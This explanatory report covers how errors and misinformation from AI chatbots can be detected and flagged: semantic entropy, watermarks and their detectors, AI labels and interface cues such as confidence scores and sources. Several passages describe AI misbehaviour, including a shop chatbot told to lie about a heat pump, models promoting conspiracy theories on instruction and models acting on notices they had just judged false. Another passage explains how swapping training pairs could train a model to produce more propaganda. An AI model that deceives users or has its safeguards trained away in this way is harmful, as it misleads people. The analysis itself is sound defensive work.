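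The method has three steps. The model writes ten answers. Software then groups answers that mean the same thing, which it judges by whether each one implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. Finally, it computes the entropy of the groups, where p is the share of answers in each group:

> semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

Suppose a chatbot answers the question about the Marlow 40 ten times from memory. Seven answers give −10 °C, two give −15 °C and one gives −25 °C. With natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats, the three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, for a total of about 0.80. Ten different answers would give the maximum, 2.30. If the developer has the chatbot decline when entropy is above 0.5, it will decline this question, even though its most common answer was right.

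Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an area under the curve of 0.79, where guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary entropy, which treats differently worded answers as different, scored 0.69. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, but the grouping can be too strict. In one case the software put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, so correct answers were scored as uncertain.

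Now suppose the chatbot learned the dealer's error in training and answers −25 °C all ten times. All the answers fall into one group, so p is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the entropy is zero. A correct answer repeated ten times, such as Paris for the capital of France, would get the same score. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is aimed only at arbitrary errors and doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

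Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats consistently. They counted an error as consistent if 15 further samples all agreed with it. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54, about chance or worse, on consistent ones. As models got larger, the varying errors became much rarer but the consistent ones did not. If that trend holds, semantic entropy will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

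Consistent errors tend to differ from one model to another. When Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model process each answer, and trained a small program, called a probe, to detect signs of error in that model's internal activity. Combining this probe with one for the first model raised the score for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's consistent errors in science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. Two models that learned from the same mistaken web pages could still share an error.

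Other successors mainly reduce the amount of computing needed, since writing ten answers takes about ten times as much as writing one. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activity, and others that predict, before the model writes anything, whether it will be right. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty at each step of a single answer and performs as well as methods that need many samples. *BEACON* (2026) instead combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals. It scored 0.82 on its own benchmark, where semantic entropy alone scored 0.60, well below its 2024 figure. Performance depends heavily on the questions, so a developer has to test a detector on the kind of question its users ask.

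### Training against manipulation

None of this stops a shop from telling its chatbot to lie. The model may have high confidence that the Marlow 40 works only down to −10 °C and still write −25 °C because the system prompt instructs it to.

Instructing a model not to write propaganda is a weak defence. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) told GPT-4o in its system prompt to be a factual assistant and not to produce propaganda, then asked it for propaganda. Their classifier labelled 99 percent of the resulting articles as propaganda, the same share as without the instruction. They then trained Llama 3.1 on 1,000 pairs of articles, each pair arguing the same point with and without propaganda techniques. The training significantly reduced the model's use of these techniques. It worked best with ORPO, which raises the probability of the article without the techniques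 and lowers that of the other in a single process.

The techniques they measured include name-calling, loaded language and appeals to fear. But in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive instruction was to present facts and evidence. A model that has unlearned name-calling can still argue calmly for a falsehood or mislead with true statements. A truth constraint addresses the problem more directly, but it weakened the case for conspiracy theories without eliminating it.

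Models can also receive false information, which matters more now that they make payments and fill in forms for people. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices about payments, passwords and schedules, each paired with a genuine one. The models rated how credible a notice was and then received a user's request to act on it. They took the harmful action on 27 to 99 percent of the notices they had just rated as untrustworthy, so a model's stated doubt doesn't reliably predict what it will do.

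Warning the models about misinformation reduced harmful actions in four of the five, but it could also block genuine requests:

| Model | Acted on false notices, before → after warning | Acted on genuine notices, before → after warning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

If 10 of every 1,000 notices are false, the warning would save a Gemini user from about 2 harmful actions but block about 400 legitimate ones. Kanaan and colleagues also trained two models on false and genuine notices. The training reduced harmful actions on real scams and false claims that the models hadn't seen, but it also made them complete fewer legitimate tasks. It protected less when the models weren't asked to rate the notice first.

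### Company rules on persuasion

Large developers treat persuasion differently in their safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally included persuasion, and the company rated GPT-4o's written persuasion a borderline medium risk in the model's system card, a safety report from August 2024. OpenAI dropped the category in the April 2025 version, instead addressing persuasion through its usage policies, which forbid political campaigning and lobbying, its rules for model behaviour, and its investigations of misuse.

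In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company tested Gemini 3 Pro against that threshold and concluded that the model had not reached it.

In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about it, reasoning that the ability was not yet well enough understood. Its usage policy does ban influence operations. Since September 2025, that policy has allowed ordinary campaign material but forbidden deceptive political content and the targeting of voters. All three companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

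A framework is a poor guide to how a model responds to a particular request. When Costello and colleagues told models to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework. Gemini 3 Pro usually followed the instruction. This is consistent with Google DeepMind's assessment, because the threshold concerns harm on a severe scale, and one conversation about a conspiracy theory falls far below it. But most deception that an ordinary user might meet, including a lie about a heat pump, also falls below it.

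### Models that anyone can download

A developer can enforce its rules on a model that runs on its own computers by refusing requests, watching for misuse and closing accounts. It loses that control over an open-weight model, whose internal numbers (the weights) it has published. Anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and write whatever system prompt they like. If the developer later finds a flaw in the safeguards, it can release a safer version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

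Safeguards trained into a model's weights remain when the model changes hands, but the next owner can train them out. Jose and colleagues needed only 1,000 pairs of articles and a single data-centre chip to make Llama 3.1 less likely to produce propaganda. Someone with the same pairs could swap the preferred and rejected articles to make the model more likely to produce it. Hackenburg and colleagues' results with Llama 3.1 8B showed that a small model is enough for many purposes.

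GPT-5.2's refusals therefore protect people talking to GPT-5.2. But a shop that wants its chatbot to recommend the Marlow 40 for a house at −18 °C can use another company's model, or download one and run it on its own server.

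## Does it help to mark text as machine-written?

A company that can't stop people from misusing its model can still try to make the model's output recognisable by building in a watermark, a statistical pattern that software can find later. Where there is no watermark, software can look for typical signs of machine writing. Publishers can also label the text as AI-written.

### Counting green words

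Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe one of the simplest methods. A model picks its text from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The watermark adds three operations to each pick:

1. Software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same key and the same previous token always give the same split.
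3. The software raises the scores of the green tokens a little, and the model then picks a token as usual.

Suppose a model describing a heat pump is equally likely to write "quiet" or "silent" next, and only "quiet" is green. At a typical setting, the watermark multiplies the odds of "quiet" by about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50 to 88 percent. After a different word, "silent" might be the green one. If the model gives a red token a probability of 99.9 percent, the watermark lowers that only to about 99.3 percent, so the watermark rarely forces a wrong word.

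To check a text, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. They don't need the model itself. The test statistic is

> z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. In a 200-token text with γ = 0.5, a writer without the key would use about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. If the detector counts 140, then z = (140 − 100)/√50, or about 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which should happen by chance about 3 times in 100,000.

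Longer texts give stronger evidence. If 70 percent of the tokens are green, as in this example, a 50-token text has a z-score of only 2.8, which is too low for detection.

In a test on 200-token passages from a small model, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4 percent. Most of the passages they missed were ones where the model had little choice of words, for example because it was reproducing memorised text. Human writing can also trigger a false alarm if it repeats a phrase many times, because the same pair of tokens gets the same colour each time. Counting each pair only once fixes this.

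### A tournament between words

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, chooses each token with a tournament instead of a green list. The model draws several candidate tokens using its normal probabilities, and the key and the few preceding tokens determine a score for each candidate. The candidates compete in pairs, and the one with the higher score advances to a new round with new scores, until one is left. A detector with the key recomputes the scores and checks whether the chosen tokens scored higher than expected by chance.

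The scores change with the preceding words, so the method doesn't favour any word overall. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves still look random, but someone who knows pi can tell afterwards that they came from its digits. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text in its Claude models.

When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, the most prominent public complaint was that it would make generated code worse, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Anthropic replied that the watermark can't change the output where only one token is right, as in most code, and that it had found no effect on quality in its own tests. Google DeepMind had earlier given some Gemini users watermarked replies and found no significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

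Outsiders can't easily check such assurances. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites research in which other watermarks made models less useful or worse at following instructions. Measuring this in Claude would require a version of the same model without the watermark, and only Anthropic has one.

Outsiders find it hard even to confirm that a watermark exists. Desyatirikov asked Claude Fable 5.1 to copy a sentence containing a number and then choose one of four fruits. If the model used a watermark key, it should favour different fruits after different numbers. Ten versions of this test found no such pattern, although Anthropic says the model is watermarked. A redesigned test found the pattern in Fable but not in two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. However, Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, more often for some numbers than for others, so the result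 was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. When Anthropic later added watermarks to the other two models, one of them showed an equally strong pattern without refusing any requests. This makes a watermark the most likely explanation, though an unwatermarked model from another company also showed a pattern that strong.

### What a watermark misses

OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, adds a statistical signal to a model's choice of words. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's own test results. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of psychology passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and in about 95 percent of those twice as long. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where word choice is less free.

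These rates are lower than the 98.4 percent that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported, even though OpenAI allowed far more false alarms. The tests used different methods and texts, so they don't show which watermark is better. Part of the reason may be that a modern chatbot usually has fewer likely choices for its next word than the small model of 2023 did, which leaves fewer chances to embed a watermark through word choice.

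A false answer can be too short for reliable watermark detection. "The Marlow 40 works down to −25 °C" has far too few tokens, and only the number is false. Editing also weakens a watermark, and a complete rewrite removes it. Google's detector for SynthID-Text can therefore give three results: watermarked, not watermarked and uncertain. Users can set the two thresholds that separate these results.

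Whoever runs the model also has to turn the watermark on. A developer can add SynthID-Text to an open-weight model with a few settings, or just as easily leave it out. A shop or a propagandist running a downloaded model can produce unmarked text without removing anything. So finding no watermark is very weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

### Detectors that need no watermark

Other detectors look for habits that are more common in machine writing than in human writing. Anthropic contrasts its watermark with detection software such as Pangram, whose makers don't have the watermark's key and rely partly on characteristic phrasing. For example, AI models use the word "quietly" more often than one might expect. Such software can check text from any model, including one whose operator doesn't want its text recognised.

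Error rates are harder to know in advance for a detector based on style than for a watermark. A watermark's false-alarm rate follows largely from the mathematics, because a writer without the key can match the pattern only by luck. A style-based detector has to be tested on samples of human writing, and the results may not carry over to other writers. Someone who naturally writes like a chatbot will trigger false alarms repeatedly. The typical chatbot style also changes as companies release new models, so an old test is a poor guide to how well a detector works now.

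The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (June 2026) concluded that software that detects machine-written text without marks was not yet mature enough to meet the quality standards in EU law. Companies may offer it as an extra and may limit access to expert users.

### When most texts are human

When machine-written texts are rare, about half of the texts that a good detector flags can be human-written. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. Among 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are machine-written, it correctly flags 900 and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so about 91 percent of its flags are right. If only 100 of the 10,000 are machine-written, the same detector correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so only about 48 percent of its flags are right.

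The table does the same calculation for the watermark results above, treating "machine-written" as text that carries the watermark in question.

| Detector | Texts caught | False alarms | Flags that are right if 10% are machine-written | Flags that are right if 1% are machine-written |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Example in the text | 90% | 1% | 91% | 48% |
| textGrain, 200 tokens | 80% | 1% | 90% | 45% |
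| textGrain, 400 tokens | 95% | 1% | 91% | 49% |
| Green list, 200 tokens | 98.4% | 0.003% | nearly 100% | 99.7% |

Doubling the length of the text lets textGrain catch many more passages, but hardly changes how much a reader can trust a flag. The false-alarm rate matters much more when machine-written text is rare. OpenAI could require stronger evidence before its detector flags a text, but the detector would then miss more watermarked texts.

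A teacher who accuses every flagged student therefore needs to know roughly how many students used AI, which is usually what the teacher is trying to find out. A flag can justify a closer look, such as asking the student to explain the essay, but it is poor grounds for a penalty.

Detectors are better suited to estimating what share of a large collection is machine-written, because an analyst can correct for known error rates. The accuracy of the estimate still depends on how well those rates were measured. In the audit of 1,500 American newspapers mentioned earlier, software flagged about 9 percent of new articles as at least partly AI-generated. With the error rates in the first row of the table, the true share would also be about 9 percent. If the false-alarm rate were 5 percent instead, the true share would be under 5 percent.

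### Who wrote it and whether it is true

Marking would help people avoid false text if machine-written text were false much more often than human text. Suppose a reader sees 1,000 texts, of which AI wrote 200, and a perfect detector marks those 200. If 10 percent of each kind are false, a reader who rejects every AI text avoids 20 false texts and loses 180 true ones. If 20 percent of AI texts and 10 percent of human texts are false, the reader avoids 40 false texts and loses 160 true ones. In both cases, the reader still sees 80 false texts that people wrote.

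A watermark doesn't show that a machine came up with the ideas in a text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that text can carry the mark because someone used Claude to translate or summarise it. The mark also doesn't show whether the text is true, since a doctor's accurate leaflet would carry it after Claude translated the leaflet into Polish, while a lie typed by hand would not.

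Knowing the source is still useful for some purposes. If 500 letters to a newspaper all carry the same company's watermark, the editor has reason to doubt that 500 people wrote them independently, even if every statement in them is true. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also mention using watermarks to catch cheating on coursework and to keep machine-written text out of training data for new models. Watermarks help less with tracing a disinformation campaign to the people behind it, because neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's detector identifies the user.

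### Labels in experiments

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers discount a message when they are told AI wrote it. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. A third of them, chosen at random, were told that an expert AI model had written it, another third were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

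The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label made no significant difference to this compared with no label. The estimated difference was 0.11 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so a reduction of more than about 2 points is unlikely. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would share it.

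Among those who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it, so readers had not simply overlooked it. Without a label, 31 percent thought AI had written the message, 39 percent thought a person had, and the rest weren't sure. Older people may be an exception, as they responded less to the AI label than to the human one, but the difference was only just significant.

The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues shows that knowing a machine wrote a message doesn't make people resist its arguments. But the researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages beforehand, so they didn't test whether labels protect people from falsehoods. Ideally, a label would leave people's response to accurate messages unchanged, as this one did. Calling the model an "expert" may also have offset some of the distrust that a plainer label would cause.

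In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang tested labels on both true and false text. In spring 2024, 433 people in China rated the credibility of eight posts about food and health that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four posts were accurate and four repeated debunked rumours. The survey software randomly chose which posts carried a red notice saying the content had been detected as AI-generated.

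Contrary to its purpose, the label made accurate posts less credible, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and false posts more credible. Readers who saw the label were therefore worse at telling the two apart. The label reduced the credibility of accurate posts more among people with a more negative attitude to AI. On one of the two topics, it also raised the credibility of false posts less among these people.

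Lin and Zhang suggest that the label helped false posts that sounded factual because it made readers think of machines as objective, and hurt the explanations in the accurate posts because it also made readers think of machines as cold. They didn't measure either belief. A simpler explanation that also fits is that the label just made readers less sure of their own judgement. A pretest had selected accurate posts that people found credible and false posts that they found fairly implausible, so this uncertainty would have pulled both sets of ratings towards the middle of the scale.

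This result comes from one experiment with eight posts, and Lin and Zhang know of no earlier study that found the same pattern. Other researchers have found that labels lower the credibility of true and false text alike. Altay and Gilardi, whom both papers cite, found that people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or a person had written them, because readers assumed that AI had done all the work. The studies found effects in different directions, but none found that a label saying only "AI wrote this" helped readers separate true text from false.

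A different notice might work better. Lin and Zhang propose a line saying that nobody has independently verified the information, which would at least address accuracy, but they haven't tested it. Another possibility is to warn readers that a text is trying to persuade them, an approach with its own body of research.

Voluntary labels have a further weakness. Since disclosing AI use costs trust, the most deceptive writers have the least reason to add one.

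### The rules in force in December 2026

Several governments now require marks or labels anyway. The table summarises what three of them require for text.

| Rule | Requirement for text | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | The company providing the AI system adds a mark that software can detect | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | The publisher adds a visible notice to AI text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |
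| China's labelling measures | Service providers mark AI-generated content, with visible notices and hidden labels in file data | 1 September 2025 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | None, since its marking duties cover images, video and audio | 2 August 2026 |

An amendment set the later EU date to give companies extra time for systems already on the market, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). That period has ended, so the duty to mark text now covers both old and new systems.

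The two EU duties fall on different people, and Silicon Canals points out that Article 50 requires visible disclosure in far fewer cases than machine-readable marking. A news site that publishes an unreviewed AI article about an election has to tell its readers that AI wrote it. If an editor checks the article and takes responsibility for it, readers may see no notice, although the text can still contain a watermark. This exception makes sense if the aim is accuracy, because careful human review improves accuracy more than a label does.

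The law leaves the technical details to the code of practice, which is voluntary. About 190 organisations have signed it, and the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50 and show in some other way that they comply.

For images, audio and video, the code requires both a watermark and signed metadata, which is information in the file about its origin. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark. Very short text is exempt, but signatories must watermark anything longer than 200 tokens, even though the result may be less reliable, according to the code. At that length, OpenAI's detector misses about one in five psychology passages.

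Signatories also have to provide a free detector. They may keep the public from using it on plain text while the results could mislead people, if they give access to experts such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have done this. An ordinary reader in the EU can therefore receive text that carries a watermark by law and be unable to check for it.

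Anthropic watermarks the output of all its listed models worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the marking to one region. OpenAI announced in October that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU over the following weeks. Developers anywhere who build on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

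China's rules put more weight on visible notices. Lin and Zhang's participants saw a notice of that general kind, which is one reason their result deserves a larger follow-up. California's law does not help someone who reads a false article written by a chatbot. In other respects it resembles the EU's law, and CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, calls the two very similar.

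None of these marking rules requires the text to be accurate. If the homeowner lives in the EU, the shop must make clear that its chatbot is an AI system, and the chatbot's longer replies must carry a watermark. A reply that wrongly gives the Marlow 40's limit as −25 °C instead of −10 °C can still meet both requirements.

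## Which interface cues help people spot a wrong answer?

Because an AI label doesn't show whether an answer is accurate, designers have also tried factuality indicators, such as confidence ratings, hedges, source links and explanations. A good indicator makes people reject more false answers while still accepting about as many true ones. Many of the indicators researchers have tested either make people reject fewer false answers and accept fewer true ones, or improve one of these results while worsening the other.

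### What "85 percent confident" means to readers

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight young Americans mock-ups of a chatbot that rated its own confidence, and asked them what the rating meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so the user didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who thinks 85 percent means the answer has already been checked will probably check it less than someone who thinks it means the chatbot is wrong about one time in seven.

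In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 79 percent said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways respondents checked an answer. They more often searched online or read the sources it gave.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as one that gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, source icons plus confident or doubtful wording, or no cue.

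Before learning the truth, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. Among people who saw a confidence cue, answers marked high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low confidence averaged 3.62. The cue therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

The researchers put high and low ratings on right and wrong answers alike, so the ratings didn't indicate which answers were right, and the experiment can't show how well reliable ratings would work. The effects of the rating and of the answer's correctness seem to add up. If every right answer had a high rating and every wrong answer a low one, the gap between right and wrong answers would be about 0.3 points, twice what the experiment found but still small. If the ratings were always mistaken, the gap would disappear.

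The differences in trust between the kinds of indicator vanished once people learned whether the answer was right. This isn't a serious problem, because people no longer need an indicator at that point. A bigger limitation is that participants only rated a picture and didn't have to accept or reject the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often people accept wrong answers or reject right ones, which are the two most important numbers.

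A confidence rating is also only as reliable as the calculation behind it. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a trivia tournament in which teams of experienced players saw suggestions from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score. When asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93 percent confidence and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87 percent. When teams changed their answers because of the scores, they were right only 52.3 percent of the time. Different people had built the AIs, so a score of 90 from one didn't mean the same as a 90 from another.

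### Doubt inside the answer

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. The best evidence that this helps comes from experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, in which people judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The exact phrase seems to matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

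Readers can't tell from a single hedge which part of an answer is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and a fourth saw the less probable words shaded red.

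None of the displays reliably made people's answers more accurate. The red shading made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because a paragraph with only a few red words looks mostly safe. The score for the whole answer and the step-by-step scores made people less confident in their own answers without making them agree with the AI more often. People who saw the step-by-step scores also did fewer web searches and opened fewer links, so the display partly replaced the checking it was supposed to encourage.

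The scores may be part of the problem. Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to select answers with good uncertainty estimates because they wanted to reflect current practice, and models often remain overconfident when they are wrong. The probability of a word is a particularly rough guide to whether an answer is correct. It can be low just because "quiet" and "silent" would both fit, but the red shading looks the same as it would over a doubtful dose.

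*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) also tested highlighting, with 400 people who answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images. Highlighting was one of three safeguards that reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at choosing when to rely on the AI. Warren and colleagues note that it also made people reject more correct answers. This is what we would expect if highlighting made people more doubtful in general.

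*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* suggests how often general doubt leads people to reject correct advice. The AI advice in its experiment was right 75 percent of the time, and participants overrode it in 30.5 percent of cases. In about two-thirds of those cases, the advice was correct.

### Sources that few people open

Sources have a better record. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

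| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 79.9% |

Explanations made people accept more of both right and wrong answers. Sources made people reject 10 percentage points more of the wrong answers and accept slightly more of the right ones. The increase for right answers could be due to chance, but the difference between the effects on right and wrong answers probably was not. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the improvement on wrong answers.

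Even with sources, participants accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. One reason is that Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot could answer. Shown only the answer, participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

Another reason is that 189 of the 308 participants in Kim and colleagues' study, which tracked clicks, never opened a source link. Most people in the survey by Warren and colleagues said they checked chatbot answers at least some of the time, but they may have been thinking of more important questions, or remembered checking more often than they did.

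| | Right when Theta was wrong | Right when Theta was right |
|---|---:|---:|
| No sources offered | 19.5% | 72.7% |
| Sources offered, none opened | 24.2% | 74.8% |
| At least one source opened | 37.0% | 81.7% |

People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. The earlier experiment with the health assistant Aida supports the view that checking itself matters, since a cue that people couldn't act on hardly changed their trust. But 63 percent of the people who opened a source for a wrong answer still got the question wrong. Kim and colleagues found that all the sources were real and relevant, which isn't true of many chatbot citations.

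Links can also reassure people who don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated answers with one citation as more trustworthy than answers with none, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with randomly chosen citations less than answers with valid ones, so they noticed some of the mismatches. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources raised people's confidence in their final answers even when Theta was wrong.

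### Evidence beside the claim

If people don't click through to the evidence, a designer can put it on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Two evidence documents opened inside the task window, and participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

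This time, 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants used 73.4 percent of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.7 percent of its wrong ones. Adding a written explanation did not significantly change either rate, though people who had one opened fewer documents.

These numbers can't be fairly compared with those for Theta, which look far worse, because the claims were different and participants could ask for more research without penalty, while Kim and colleagues made people commit to an answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues also had no group without evidence, so their study can't show how much of the result was due to the evidence. Participants who trusted the AI more, and so had more need to check it, tended to use the evidence less.

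Excerpts help most when they settle the question quickly. For the Marlow 40, one line from the manufacturer's data sheet would be enough. Answers based on research papers are harder to check. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches each to evidence in the source papers. It shows which claims have no support and what the answer left out. They had 26 NASA scientists and engineers edit AI-written drafts, once with this tool and once with ordinary source links.

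The tool lowered the researchers' trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but they left about as much of the AI's text unchanged as before (75 percent, compared with 73). They also found the tool harder to use. These percentages reflect how much text the researchers edited rather than how many errors they caught, so correcting one crucial number would barely change them. Still, the extra doubt seems to have led to little extra work, perhaps because people aimed to finish each task in 20 minutes.

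Telling people what is wrong with an answer takes less effort than giving them the means to find out. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers, one of them deliberately worse, and asked which they trusted more. They then repeated each pair with truthful notes, such as a note that the answer had no traceable origin. The workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them.

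That is a large change, but the notes almost revealed the solution, and people asked the same question twice may guess what the researcher wants. A real system would have to identify which of its answers were poor. The 84 may be the more surprising number. Without notes, the workers often preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

### Explanations for and against

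Explanations were a poor cue in Kim and colleagues' experiment because most of them supported Theta's answer whether or not it was right. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that Brazil had more than two-thirds of South America's people, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 83.3 percent of the wrong answers without such a contradiction and 69.7 percent of those with one, so they usually missed or ignored it.

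Whether explanations help people spot a wrong answer may depend on how much effort they take to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them was easier than solving the task. People's own opinions also get in the way. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in a model's reasoning depended mainly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when the reasoning was flawed.

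A system could instead show arguments against its own answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

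There were five conditions, with 25 people assigned to each. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw a one-sided explanation, arguments for and against the answer, the full reasoning the model wrote before answering, or a summary of that reasoning. Palod and colleagues define the false trust rate as

> false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

The last column of the table shows the area under the curve (0.5 means guessing), calculated from people's acceptance rates under the same assumption as in Higham's example.

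| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers kept | False trust | Telling right from wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 60.4% | 47.3% | 0.54 |
| One-sided explanation | 42.0% | 74.0% | 43.9% | 0.62 |
| Summary of reasoning | 49.0% | 66.0% | 43.6% | 0.61 |
| Full reasoning | 46.0% | 75.0% | 41.9% | 0.66 |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 67.7% | 40.9% | 0.65 |

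The data are too thin to support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improves people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The percentages work out to 45 of 110 wrong answers accepted with the two-sided explanation and 52 of 110 with the bare answer, a difference of seven. Each person made eight judgements, so the judgements aren't independent. Even if they were, the true difference in false trust could plausibly be anywhere from 20 percentage points in favour of the two-sided explanation to 7 points against it.

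The full reasoning also did just as well overall. People in both conditions judged 60.4 percent of the answers correctly, and the conditions differed mainly in how readily people accepted an answer. Compared with the bare answer, the full reasoning raised the share of right answers people kept by nearly 15 points and left their rejection of wrong answers unchanged. Palod and colleagues' own figures therefore suggest that the reasoning improved people's judgement, contrary to their claim that reasoning traces persuade without informing.

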